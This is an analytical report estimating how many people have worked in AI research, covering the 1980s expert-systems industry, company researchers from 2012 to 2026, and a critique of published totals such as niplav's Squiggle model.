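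The figures for tools come from a newsletter for managers, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), and include the sellers' consulting income. The newsletter's staff called their method "less than scientific" and noted that the research firm Ovum had published figures about twice as high. They thought Ovum had overlooked discounts.

The Commerce Department's figures support the lower estimate. American AI software vendors had sales of about $200 million in 1993, more than double their 1988 sales, so the 1988 total must have been below $100 million.

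There is less evidence for other countries. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) reports that much of the work in Europe outside Britain took place inside large electronics companies such as Siemens, Bull and Olivetti. Sales figures would miss most of this in-house work. Forecasts are also unreliable. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence European Market Opportunities* (1986) predicted an $800 million market by 1991, but in 1993 the whole world outside North America accounted for only about $300 million.

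### From revenue to employees

Symbolics is the best company for calculating revenue per employee, although accounts of its size disagree. Phillips reports 300 employees in early 1984. An insider's account in History of CG's *symbolics graphics division* gives a peak of more than 650 in 1985, while Graylin and colleagues report over 1,000 at an unspecified date. Revenue per employee comes to about $106,000 in 1985 if the company had 650 employees, and $114,000 in 1986 if it had 1,000. A middle value of $110,000 therefore fits either account, but if Symbolics still had only 650 employees in 1986, the figure for that year would be about $175,000.

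LMI had sales of $10 million in 1984 and 170 employees in 1985, or about $59,000 per employee. That figure is probably too low for the whole industry, because LMI was spending its investors' money and had hired well ahead of its sales. The high estimate below uses $80,000.

Symbolics had revenue of $104 million in 1987. If it still had 58% of the market, all makers of Lisp machines took in about $179 million that year. The closest figure in time for tool sellers is the $88 million for 1988. General software consultants earned at least another $20 million from expert systems in 1989.

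Companies that built expert systems for their own use are much harder to count because they had no sales to report. Alan Kernoff's directory, *Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), names 38 large companies and institutes that were recruiting AI staff. In 1993 American companies spent $171 million building such systems themselves, compared with $150 million in sales by vendors. If the ratio was the same in 1988, they spent about $100 million that year, enough to employ about 900 people at $110,000 each.

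That figure could easily be too low, because a manager might not have recorded the time of an engineer who spent a few months on a small system. By 1993, 70–80% of the 500 largest American companies used AI in some way. If 375 of them each had eight people working on it in 1987, the total would be 3,000, and with 20 people each it would be 7,500. Both group sizes are guesses.

| US employment around 1987 | Low | Middle | High |
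|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed revenue per employee | $175,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 |
| Makers of Lisp machines | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Tool sellers and consultants | 600 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Groups inside other companies | 900 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| Total | 2,500 | 5,600 | 12,200 |

The high estimate for tool sellers also uses Ovum's larger market.

The middle estimate for Lisp machines agrees with the known staff figures. Symbolics and LMI together had 71% of the market and between 820 and 1,170 employees. If the other makers employed as many people per dollar of sales, the total would be between 1,150 and 1,650.

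The middle estimate for tool sellers may be somewhat low:

| Company | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp | 200 | $22 million revenue in 1989, at $110,000 each |
| Carnegie Group | 175 | reported for 1992 |
| AICorp, with 1st Class | 140 | reported for 1990 |
| Teknowledge | 130 | $14 million revenue in 1988, at $110,000 each |
| Gold Hill | 85 | reported peak |

These companies account for about 730 people, which leaves only 270 for Inference, Aion, Neuron Data, dozens of smaller sellers and all the consultants. The staff counts come from different dates, but some companies had already cut staff when they were counted. Teknowledge was also spending far more than it earned, losing $10 million in 1988, so it may have had more than 130 employees.

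The number of Lisp machines gives a weak check on the number of users. Graylin and colleagues quote an estimate of about 7,000 installed worldwide by 1988, with the remark that there might be more machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Universities and military contractors had many of them. This count makes the middle estimate for companies' in-house groups more likely, but it does not rule out the high one, because companies also built expert systems on ordinary computers.

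North America had two-thirds of the world market in 1993, so multiplying the American totals by 1.5 gives a worldwide workforce of 8,400, with a range of 3,800 to 18,300. The multiplier may be a little high for 1987, because American companies made most of the world's Lisp machines.

### How many of them did research

Most of the people in this industry wrote rules, sold products, built machines or helped customers. Even the companies that wanted to sell software often ended up doing custom work. Phillips found that custom applications brought in 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986 and 70% around 1990. Half of Teknowledge's sales in late 1985 came from services and a quarter from software. From 1988 to 1990, consulting brought in most of Inference's revenue and all of its profit.

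Using existing tools to write rules for a customer was not research by the OECD's definition, even when it was hard to find an expert who could explain how they made decisions. Some early projects are harder to classify, because companies were still finding out whether the technology worked. Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 banks that were leaders in the field in 1988 and found working expert systems at 19. Of the 12 banks they studied closely, at least seven had put their systems into use within the previous year. Much of the earlier work in banking must therefore have consisted of trials, many with uncertain outcomes, but most of these probably tested a product someone else had invented.

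Building tools could include research on new ways of reasoning, but Inference's work adapting its shell to several kinds of computers was mostly engineering. Symbolics spent heavily on R&D, but much of it went into displays, printers, networks and an operating system. Some of this was original research in computing, though not in AI.

Plausibly, 5% of the workforce developed new methods, 20% built tools and 75% did everything else. The last group is so large because more than half of the people in the middle estimate worked in other companies' in-house groups, usually with purchased tools.

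| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a researcher | people developing new methods | the same, plus a quarter of tool builders | the same, plus all tool builders |
| Share of workforce | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| US researchers, from 5,600 employees | 280 | 560 | 1,400 |
| Researchers worldwide, from 8,400 | 420 | 840 | 2,100 |

Research budgets suggest that 25% is too high. According to the Commerce Department's assessment, American AI research cost a little over $200 million a year in the early 1990s, and companies did about half of it. Large companies may have spent another $50–100 million on internal projects. At the cost per researcher used earlier, $150,000 in 1987 or about $170,000 in 1990, this would pay for roughly 900 to 1,200 company researchers. Those researchers included people working on speech, vision and defence, so the expert-systems industry is unlikely to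 have had 1,400 of its own unless company research shrank a lot after 1987.

The narrow definition includes even fewer people, because it requires work on general methods. Job descriptions alone are not enough to identify them. For example, Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to give computers common sense by entering facts about everyday life by hand. The staff's daily work resembled that of engineers writing rules for a bank, but Cyc belongs in the narrow count because its aim was far more general.

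### The peak and the fall

The steepest fall after 1987 was in Lisp machines. Symbolics' product sales dropped from $102 million in 1986 to $56 million in 1988, as customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations. LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and Symbolics later cut its workforce to 450. Johnson and colleagues report that the four leading shell companies also lost money and cut staff in 1987–88.

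Sales of expert-system tools nevertheless kept growing. Estimated spending on Lisp machines, tools, consulting and in-house projects totalled about $387 million in 1987. North American spending on expert systems in 1993 was about $350 million, or $275 million in 1987 prices, which was 29% less than the 1987 total. Without Lisp machines, spending rose from $208 million to $275 million, though this depends on the rough figure for in-house work. The number of people building expert systems may therefore have fallen much less than the collapse of the best-known companies suggests.

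If employment fell in line with spending, the worldwide workforce would have dropped from 8,400 in 1987 to about 5,900 in 1993. If a constant 10% of them were researchers, the number of researchers would have fallen by only 250. That would barely change the total under the middle definition, because the paper counts imply about 7,800 full-time AI researchers in 1987, assuming one researcher-year per paper. The total under the narrow definition would change even less.

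Under the broad definition, it is uncertain whether the field shrank after 1987. Adding the industry's other workers to the 7,800 researchers gives about 15,000 people in that year. By 1993 the total had risen to about 23,000 if the number of researchers grew as fast as the number of papers, or fallen to 13,000 if it stayed the same. The broad count therefore peaked in the 1980s only if the number of researchers grew slowly or not at all afterwards.

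### The effect on the total

If the industry's workforce rose evenly from zero in 1980 to 8,400 in 1987, fell to 5,900 by 1993 and then stayed level until 2000, it did about 113,000 person-years of work, including 11,000 of research. The low and high employment estimates give totals of 51,000 and 247,000 person-years.

The importance of the other 102,000 person-years depends on how much research each paper represents:

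| | 0.3 researcher-years per paper | 1 researcher-year per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Research up to 2000 | 100,000 | 340,000 |
| Increase from other expert-systems work | 100% | 30% |
| Research up to 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |
| Increase from other expert-systems work | 9% | 3% |

The totals up to 2026 assume that the number of papers stayed at its 2024 level for two more years.

Under the middle definition, the industry adds only the research that never led to a paper. If that was half of the industry's research, it adds about 5,500 researcher-years, which is 2% to 6% of the total up to 2000 and at most 0.5% of the total up to 2026.

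A consistent broad count would also include today's AI development workers, which makes the 1980s look even smaller. The American part of that workforce alone, at the size Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated for March 2026, would do 113,000 person-years of work in less than three months.

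## How many AI researchers have companies employed since 2012?

Companies probably employed the equivalent of about 3,000 full-time AI researchers worldwide in 2012 and about 60,000 in late 2026. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Both use the middle definition, so they include doctoral-level research that companies never published. They leave out research done by AI agents.

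Published estimates of the AI workforce vary far more than this. Those published between 2017 and 2020 ranged from fewer than 10,000 people to nearly 480,000. All but one came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI software to other businesses.

### Seven estimates in four years

| Published | Estimate | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | under 10,000 | people active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years |
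| December 2017 (Tencent) | 200,000–300,000 | AI researchers and industry practitioners |
| 2018 | 22,064 | people on LinkedIn with a doctorate, AI terms in their profile and programming skills |
| 2018 | at most 90,000 | the same, with no limit on the date of the doctorate |
| 2019 | 36,524 | people who described themselves online as AI specialists |
| 2019 | 22,400 | authors of papers at 21 conferences in 2018 |
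| 2020 | 477,956 | people in technical AI roles, including engineering and data jobs |

The first estimate was meant to cover everyone able to build machine-learning systems, but few engineers present papers at academic conferences. The Chinese internet company Tencent included people who worked with AI in industry, which is probably the main reason its figure was at least 20 times as large. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) points out that Element AI had an incentive to make experts look scarce, because companies that cannot hire their own experts are more likely to pay for outside help. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said he wanted to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

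For its 2018 report, Element AI searched LinkedIn for terms such as "deep learning" and "computer vision", together with programming tools such as Python and TensorFlow. According to IndustryWeek, the search covered people who had earned a doctorate since 2015, but BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports that they had to have earned it by 2015, so that they had some work experience. Removing the date limit raised the total from 22,064 to as many as 90,000. That fits IndustryWeek's version better, because two or three years of new graduates could hardly have added 68,000 people. If IndustryWeek is right, the often-quoted 22,064 covers only recent graduates.

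The result also depended heavily on the search terms. When Element AI required more specific tools, such as Torch and Caffe, to exclude people who used "AI" as a buzzword, it found only 6,138 people.

Element AI (2019) reported that the number of specialists had grown by 66% in a year, while the number of people publishing at leading conferences had grown by only 19%. Specialist numbers are unlikely to have grown more than three times as fast as author numbers, so many people who already worked with data had probably just added AI to their profiles.

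The conference count rose from about 5,400 people in the 2018 report to 22,400 in the 2019 report, mainly because Element AI searched 21 conferences instead of three. Growth of 19% alone would have raised the count to only about 6,400. VentureBeat reports that the number of authors rose 36% from 2015 to 2018, or about 11% a year. This is the only growth rate in the series that seems to compare counts made in the same way.

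The total in Element AI (2020) was 13 times the previous one, partly because it also included machine-learning engineers, data architects and people who install AI systems. If the number of specialists had grown by another 66%, it would have reached about 61,000. In that case, the wider definition accounts for the remaining factor of almost eight. Few people employed in the AI industry did fundamental research, according to the same edition.

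### What company records show

Counting researchers company by company avoids the problems of online profiles, but companies seldom publish how many AI researchers they employ. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, files public accounts in Britain. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that the accounts for 2019 to 2024 do not give the average number of staff, because other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, formally employ them. The accounts show only what DeepMind paid for their work, £1.01 billion in 2024.

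Estimating a headcount from DeepMind's £1.01 billion is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the assumed cost per employee. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards. DeepMind's £1.01 billion would pay for about 440 people at £2.3 million each, or nearly 3,400 at £300,000 each.

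OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its early US tax returns are public. They show about 50 employees in 2016. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and moved most of its staff there, so later returns are much less useful.

According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, OpenAI had 375 employees early in 2023, Cohere had 150 and Anthropic had 85. Together, these three start-ups, which develop language models, employed 610 people, including managers and support staff. Most company research in 2022 must therefore have taken place elsewhere, mainly at large technology companies.

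The number of researchers at those companies can only be estimated, and any of the rough figures below could be wrong by a factor of two. The figures include engineers who develop new methods but not those who build products with existing ones.

| Assumed AI research staff | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google Brain | 250 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 400 | 900 |
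| Facebook (later Meta) | 20 | 250 | 900 |
| Microsoft | 250 | 600 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI | – | 50 | 250 |
| Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba | 50 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Amazon, Apple, Huawei, IBM, Nvidia and Samsung | 600 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 1,190 | 5,000 | 12,050 |

The famous deep-learning laboratories employed very few AI researchers in 2012. Google Brain was a small project that had started the year before, and Facebook did not open its AI laboratory until 2013. Most AI researchers at companies worked in older groups on speech, vision, translation and search.

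The number of notable models a company has produced is a poor substitute for a count of its AI researchers. Epoch AI's list of notable models from 2014 to 2025, which Stanford HAI reprints, includes 59 from OpenAI and 42 from Microsoft, although Microsoft had many more AI researchers for most of that time.

### Estimating the companies missing from the list

Conference authors give a rough idea of how many researchers worked at other companies:

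company researchers = conference authors × share who work at companies ÷ share of company researchers who publish there in a given year

Element AI's figures imply about 18,800 authors at the 21 conferences in 2017. Both shares are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2017 | 18,800 | 18,800 | 18,800 |
| Share who work at companies | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Share of company researchers who publish there | 70% | 50% | 35% |
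| Company researchers | 4,000 | 9,400 | 19,000 |

If the middle result is right, the other companies employed about 4,400 researchers, in addition to the 5,000 assumed for the listed companies. The low result is less than 5,000, so it could be right only if some of the assumed sizes are too large.

If the listed companies made up the same share of the total in 2022, there were about 23,000 company researchers that year, with a range of 9,600 to 45,000. Their share was probably smaller in 2012, when many researchers worked for speech-software firms, electronics manufacturers and defence contractors. Multiplying the 1,190 by 2.5 instead of 1.9 to allow for this gives about 3,000 company researchers in 2012, with a reasonable range of 1,000 to 6,000.

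This method has some of the same gaps as other counts of published work. The conferences were all in English, and Element AI acknowledged that its count left out research that think tanks and AI laboratories published elsewhere. Some authors who list a company affiliation are doctoral students on internships, so a count of university researchers would also include them.

### What job profiles add

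The largest recent dataset comes from interface, a European technology policy think tank. Its *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) identifies about 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries as of September 2025. The count is based on records of 616 million people from the data company Revelio Labs, drawn mostly from public online profiles.

The report calls these 1.6 million people "technical", but its own categories are broader. A language model sorted them into three tiers:

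| Tier | Who belongs to it | Number in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | people in non-technical jobs at AI companies, or in other fields with an interest in AI | nearly 25,000 |
| 1 | software developers and data scientists who do not build advanced AI | over 75,000 |
| 2 | people who develop, apply or research deep learning | over 17,000 |

Only Tier 2 is likely to include many researchers, and even there many people apply existing methods. Tier 2 makes up about 15% of the total in Germany and 14% in San Francisco. The worldwide share is probably lower, because India has more people in the other two tiers than any other country. If that share is between 10% and 15%, Tier 2 has 160,000 to 240,000 people outside China.

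The sorting was not very accurate, as the language model agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. Interface considers broad patterns reliable despite these errors, but the errors may not cancel out, especially for a small group. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people belong in Tier 2, and the model puts a fifth of the people in each tier into one of the other two at random. It would correctly identify 120 of the 150 and wrongly add 85 of the other 850, giving a count of 205, which is 37% too high.

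Profiles also depend on how people describe themselves. Interface reports that the number of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates who added AI skills to their profiles rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025, but the number of people there who could do AI research must have grown much less. Job titles change too. "Machine learning engineer" was a rare title in 2012, and many people now called data scientists would once have been called statisticians or analysts.

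Using today's profiles to count past researchers causes errors in both directions. People may describe a job they held in 2012 in current terms, which makes the early numbers too high. Others retired before they had any reason to create a profile, so the count misses them.

Comparing two snapshots is also risky. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of Finland's AI workforce with a Finnish degree rose from 50% to 59%. Interface attributes changes like this partly to investment in education, but a whole workforce seldom changes that much in 17 months, so some of the shift may be an artifact of the data. Interface's count of 207,000 people in Bengaluru is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. If India has 16% of the 1.6 million, or about 256,000 people, Bengaluru would have four-fifths of them, which is implausible given the size of the industry in Hyderabad, Delhi and Pune.

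The most serious gap is China's domestic workforce, which interface left out because Chinese workers seldom use the platforms that the data come from. Element AI's LinkedIn searches had the same weakness. The gap matters because the Chinese company Alibaba alone produced 11 of the 95 notable models of 2025, nearly as many as Google.

### Authors and inventors

Zeki's headcount, which Stanford HAI publishes, does not depend on how people describe themselves, and it gives a very different picture of where AI work takes place:

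| | Authors and inventors, 2025 | With a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42% |
| India | 50,460 | 19% |
| Germany | 48,520 | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51% |
| Canada | 31,450 | 37% |
| France | 18,820 | 41% |

Zeki finds more than four times as many people in the United States as in India, whereas interface finds only slightly more. This is probably because India has many software and data workers who seldom publish or release their own work. In Germany, however, Zeki finds nearly three times as many people as interface has in Tier 2. Many of them probably work at universities or contribute to AI only occasionally.

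Across all 21 countries, about 194,000 of the 523,000 authors and inventors have a doctorate. The number of company researchers with doctorates in those countries must be far lower, because the 194,000 include professors and people who spend little time on AI. Like interface's data, Zeki's exclude China, so combining the two does not fill that gap. The American total is less than half of CSET's estimate of 519,000 AI development workers, as expected for a count based on published output.

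### Staff at the largest laboratories in 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, has the best current staff figures for an AI company. The last two Anthropic figures below are from that filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

| | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
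|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | – | 4,500 (March) |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 940 | 5,300 (September) |

Anthropic's workforce roughly tripled every year over this period, and OpenAI's more than doubled. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year, though Reuters could not confirm this. The new jobs were to be in sales, product development and engineering as well as research.

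Revenue doesn't help in checking these numbers, although it did for the expert-systems companies of the 1980s. Anthropic took in $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) found that the later figure was only slightly less than Nvidia's. Dividing Anthropic's latest revenue of about $35 billion by the earlier ratio would give an estimate of 25,000 employees, but the company had 5,300.

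Staff costs are also misleading here. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. If its workforce grew at a steady rate from the end of 2024, it had about 3,200 employees on average over that period, and each cost an average of nearly $2 million a year. Much of that was stock, whose value depends more on the company's share price than on how much work people do.

Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, is harder to estimate because Alphabet does not report its staff separately. A guess of 6,000 employees falls between Anthropic's latest total and OpenAI's planned one. If OpenAI reaches 8,000, the three companies will employ about 19,300 people. If 40% of their working time goes to research, which is also a guess, that is the equivalent of about 7,700 full-time researchers.

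### An estimate for late 2026

Interface's data can be turned into an estimate for all companies with four more assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals outside China, September 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Share in Tier 2 | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Share of those who work at companies | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of their time spent on research | 15% | 25% | 40% |
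| Multiplier to include China | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Company researchers, FTE | 19,000 | 53,000 | 131,000 |
| After another year's growth of 15% | 22,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |

The highest multiplier for China assumes that it has 41% of the world's company researchers, the same as its share of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024. The share of time spent on research affects the estimate most and is the least certain assumption. The low and high estimates are both unlikely, because each requires all four assumptions to be wrong in the same direction.

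Under the middle estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would employ about 13% of the world's company AI researchers. The other 52,000 would work at other technology companies, at smaller AI firms, and in industries such as cars, finance and medicine. That is plausible, but it would make growth at the best-known laboratories a poor guide to growth in company research as a whole.

Papers provide a partly independent check. The middle conversion from papers to researchers gave 258,000 full-time researchers in 2024. If companies' share of researchers matched their share of AI papers, which was 7.1% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, they would have employed between 18,000 and 30,000 of them. If companies publish only half of their research, the range becomes 37,000 to 59,000. Steady growth from 23,000 company researchers in 2022 to 60,000 in 2026 would give about 37,000 in 2024, at the bottom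 of that range.

### The company series from 2012 to 2026

| Company researchers worldwide, FTE | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 2017 | 4,000 | 9,400 | 19,000 |
| 2022 | 9,600 | 23,000 | 45,000 |
| Late 2026 | 22,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Growth per year, 2012–26 | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| Growth per year, 2017–22 | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Growth per year, 2022–26 | 23% | 27% | 35% |
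| Researcher-years, 2012–26 | 100,000 | 260,000 | 560,000 |

The growth rates for 2017–22 are nearly identical because all three series are based on the assumption that company research as a whole grew as fast as it did at the listed companies. The growth rate over the full period is much less certain than it looks in the table. It would be 10% a year if the high estimate for 2012 and the low estimate for 2026 were correct, and 43% if the low estimate for 2012 and the high estimate for 2026 were correct.

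The faster growth after 2022 may also be partly due to a change in method, since the 2026 figures come from job profiles and the earlier ones do not. Hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that some of the acceleration is real, but the two companies account for a small part of the total. If the true figure for 2026 were 48,000 instead of 60,000, the middle series would show no acceleration.

Even so, company research has almost certainly grown faster than the field's published output, which increased by about 9% a year from 2013 to 2024. Companies started from a low base and still employ a minority of researchers under the middle definition. The estimated 37,000 company researchers in 2024 are about a seventh of the 258,000 researchers implied by papers, or nearly half of the lowest estimate of the total, 77,000.

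About 60% of the 260,000 researcher-years in the middle series date from after 2022, when companies were publishing less of their work.

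## What totals have been published, and why do they differ?

Very few people have tried to estimate the total. The forecaster niplav (2025) estimated it at 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million. Most other attempts to measure the field give its size relative to computer science, its growth rate, or the number of people working in it at one time. Turning any of these into a total requires further assumptions.

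### AI as a share of computer science

In their 2014 survey for MIRI, Muehlhauser and Sinick asked how big the field of AI was and had been in the past. They mostly compared AI with computer science, because many database errors cancel out in a ratio. If Microsoft Academic Search missed a third of all papers, AI's share would still be right as long as the database missed the same fraction in both fields.

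| Share of computer science | AI alone | Including machine learning, vision and language |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Papers, 2005–10 | 10% | 20% |
| Conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 16% | up to 39% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

Other evidence also pointed to about 10%. Six of the 46 Turing Awards, the best-known prize in computing, were for work on AI. The IEEE, an engineers' association, had 8% as many members in its computational intelligence society as in its computer society.

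The figures for organisations are much higher, which Muehlhauser and Sinick called a puzzle. They suggested that the two communities might have different norms, or that the database might count organisations inconsistently. Double counting probably explains the 192%, because a university with researchers in all four subjects appears four times in the AI total but only once under computer science.

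The 63% is high for a different reason. A university probably needs only a few AI papers to count as an AI organisation, even if most of its computer scientists work on other things. Larger units are more likely to include some AI work, so the share rises from 10% of papers to 16% of authors and 63% of organisations. Papers are therefore the best guide to how much work people did.

Converting AI's share of computer science into a number of researchers requires knowing how many computer science researchers there are. Muehlhauser and Sinick cite a US government figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States. If 10% to 20% of them worked on AI, there were about 2,700 to 5,300 American AI researchers. This estimate is probably too low, because the government counts most professors as teachers.

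The survey also cites Microsoft's database, which listed 260,000 people who had written AI papers. If they averaged one to three years of full-time AI research each, the total up to about 2013 would be roughly 260,000 to 780,000 researcher-years. At 0.3 to 1 researcher-year per paper, the paper counts imply 330,000 to 1.1 million up to the end of 2012. These ranges overlap a good deal, but the average of one to three years is a guess.

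Muehlhauser and Sinick declined to estimate how fast the number of AI researchers had grown, because they had not studied the question closely enough. They offered a "very weak proxy", the number of researchers of all kinds in OECD countries, which grew by 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005. The number of AI papers grew by about 8% a year over roughly the same period. Society membership would have been even more misleading, because the AI group within the main American computing society had 3,500 members in 1978 but reported only "more than 1,000" at the time of the survey, although the field had grown many times over.

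### American computing jobs as a stand-in

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, asked how much of AI's progress over five decades came from computing power and how much from people. They measured people by the number of Americans employed as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists", using census data from 1970 to 2022. They measured computing power by adding up American investment in computers, converting it into calculations per second, and subtracting machines that had worn out or become obsolete.

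They combined the two in a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is computing power, L is the number of people, and A is productivity, which also covers anything the other terms leave out. Doubling the number of people raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by 15%.

The weight of 0.8 on labour comes from the US national accounts. In 2017, companies that sold research and development services paid their employees about 80% of the value they added. In standard economic theory, labour's share of income in a competitive market equals its weight in this kind of formula. Douglas and Verstyuk therefore did not have to choose the weight to fit the data on AI.

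They compared the formula with several measures of output, including papers, patents, chess ratings and results on standard AI tests. Computing power doubled about every two years. With a weight of 0.2, that alone would double output every ten years, which is how fast papers and patents grew, so the formula matches their growth only if the workforce did not grow. If the number of people also grew by 5% a year, the formula would predict output growth of about 11% a year instead of 7%. Papers and patents grew more slowly than the formula predicts, mostly lying above its line in the early decades and below it in the last one.

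The formula still accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, but almost any two series that rise steadily for decades will match closely.

Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that their job category is much broader than AI, and they assume that AI researchers make up a constant share of it. In a category of a million people, a 1% share would mean 10,000 AI researchers and a 10% share would mean 100,000. The formula fits equally well either way, because a different value of A offsets the difference. The series can therefore show how fast the number of AI researchers grew, but not how many there were.

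Even the growth rate is right only if AI's share of the workforce was constant, and it probably was not. AI's share of new American doctorates in computer science rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021. If its share of the workforce rose as fast, the number of AI researchers grew about six percentage points a year faster than the series shows. Douglas and Verstyuk raise the same doubt about computing power, because the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 1% of American investment in computers in 2001 to 18% in 2022, but they do not adjust the number of researchers for a changing share.

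They also report that the AI winters do not stand out in their analysis. This is only weak evidence that research kept growing, because most systems analysts worked on ordinary business software and an AI winter would hardly have affected their jobs.

### niplav's total

niplav was interested in whether there might be a cleverer route to intelligence than deep learning. One argument against this is that smart people have looked for about 75 years without finding one, and niplav wanted to know how many person-years that search had taken. The estimate was an entry in a contest for rough calculations. niplav wrote the original model by hand in Squiggle, a programming language for working with uncertain numbers, and then had an AI tool revise it.

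The revised model begins with 10 to 12 people at the Dartmouth workshop and multiplies them by four or five to include researchers who were not there, which gives about 40 to 60. It then applies a different range of growth rates to each period. Squiggle treats each range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value. Starting with 49 people and using the middle of every range gives:

| Period | Growth per year | Middle value | Researchers at the end |
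|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–74 | 8% to 15% | 11.4% | 340 |
| 1974–80 (AI winter) | −5% to 10% | 2.2% | 390 |
| 1980–87 | 8% to 15% | 11.4% | 840 |
| 1987–93 (AI winter) | −5% to 10% | 2.2% | 960 |
| 1993–2012 | 8% to 15% | 11.4% | 7,500 |
| 2012–25 | 15% to 40% | 26.9% | 166,000 |

Adding up the researchers in every year from 1956 to 2025 gives about 830,000. This is about half of niplav's mean of 1.7 million. The mean is higher because high growth rates compound into very large totals in some of the model's results. About half of the results are below 900,000, so the mean is a poor guide to a typical result.

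The code also contains a mistake. For 1994 to 2011, it uses a formula meant for the years between the two winters, which skips the second winter and applies normal growth from 1980 onwards. At middle values, the number of researchers jumps from 960 in 1993 to 1,790 in 1994 and reaches 11,300 in 2011. It then falls by a third to 7,500 in 2012, the year AlexNet set off the boom, because the code switches to the correct formula. The mistake raises the total only from 830,000 to 860,000, because most of the work comes later.

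The code includes a test that checks whether the number of researchers fell between 1973 and 1975, during the first AI winter. The test would fail, because the number rises by 14% at middle values and rises slightly even with the lowest growth rates in both ranges. The model is probably closer to the truth than the test, since membership of the main American AI group grew quickly in the 1970s.

The growth rates matter far more than the mistake. Varying one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, changes the number of researchers in 2025 as follows:

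| Input | Range | Researchers in 2025 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after 2012 | 15% to 40% | 46,000–596,000 | 13-fold |
| Growth before 2012, outside the winters | 8% to 15% | 42,000–660,000 | 16-fold |
| Growth during the winters | −5% to 10% | 69,000–400,000 | 6-fold |
| Researchers in 1956 | 40 to 60 | 135,000–203,000 | 1.5-fold |

The range for normal growth before 2012 looks narrow, but it compounds over 44 years, compared with 13 years for the range after 2012. niplav gives no sources for these rates.

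A model that works backwards from a recent headcount would be much less sensitive to the growth rate. If the field had 166,000 researchers in 2025, growth of 15% a year gives a total of about 1.2 million, and growth of 40% gives about 490,000. These totals, which differ by a factor of 2.4, come from dividing the headcount by the equivalent continuous growth rates of 0.14 and 0.336 (the r/g shortcut). In niplav's model, growth of 15% a year after 2012 gives a total of about 410,000, and growth of 40% gives about 2.2 million, a difference of more than a factor of five.

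Other evidence suggests that the model's middle values are too low for several decades:

| Year | niplav's model, middle values | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 130 | fewer than about 150 worldwide, from ARPA budgets |
| 1987 | 840 | 1,250–1,700 paid by the US government alone |
| 2013 | 9,500 | at least 31,000, from papers |
| 2024 | 131,000 | 77,000–619,000, from papers |

The model's numbers then catch up because they grow by 27% a year after 2012, three times as fast as the number of papers. Its total of 860,000 is close to the lowest total from papers, 0.9 million, only because its low numbers before 2012 and fast growth afterwards roughly cancel out. In the model, 87% of the work dates from 2012 or later, whereas about 65% of papers date from 2013 or later.

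niplav also does not define an AI researcher, and the model adds up headcounts without adjusting for part-time work. If the average researcher spent 40% of their time on AI research, the 860,000 person-years would be only about 340,000 researcher-years.

### Epoch AI's estimate of today's researchers

*GATE* (2025), which documents Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy, starts from a count of about 20,000 people who wrote machine-learning papers in 2019. It then assumes a ballpark figure of 50,000 AI researchers today. The 2019 count is close to Element AI's 22,400 authors at 21 conferences in 2018, so it probably covers a similar group and misses most people who publish elsewhere.

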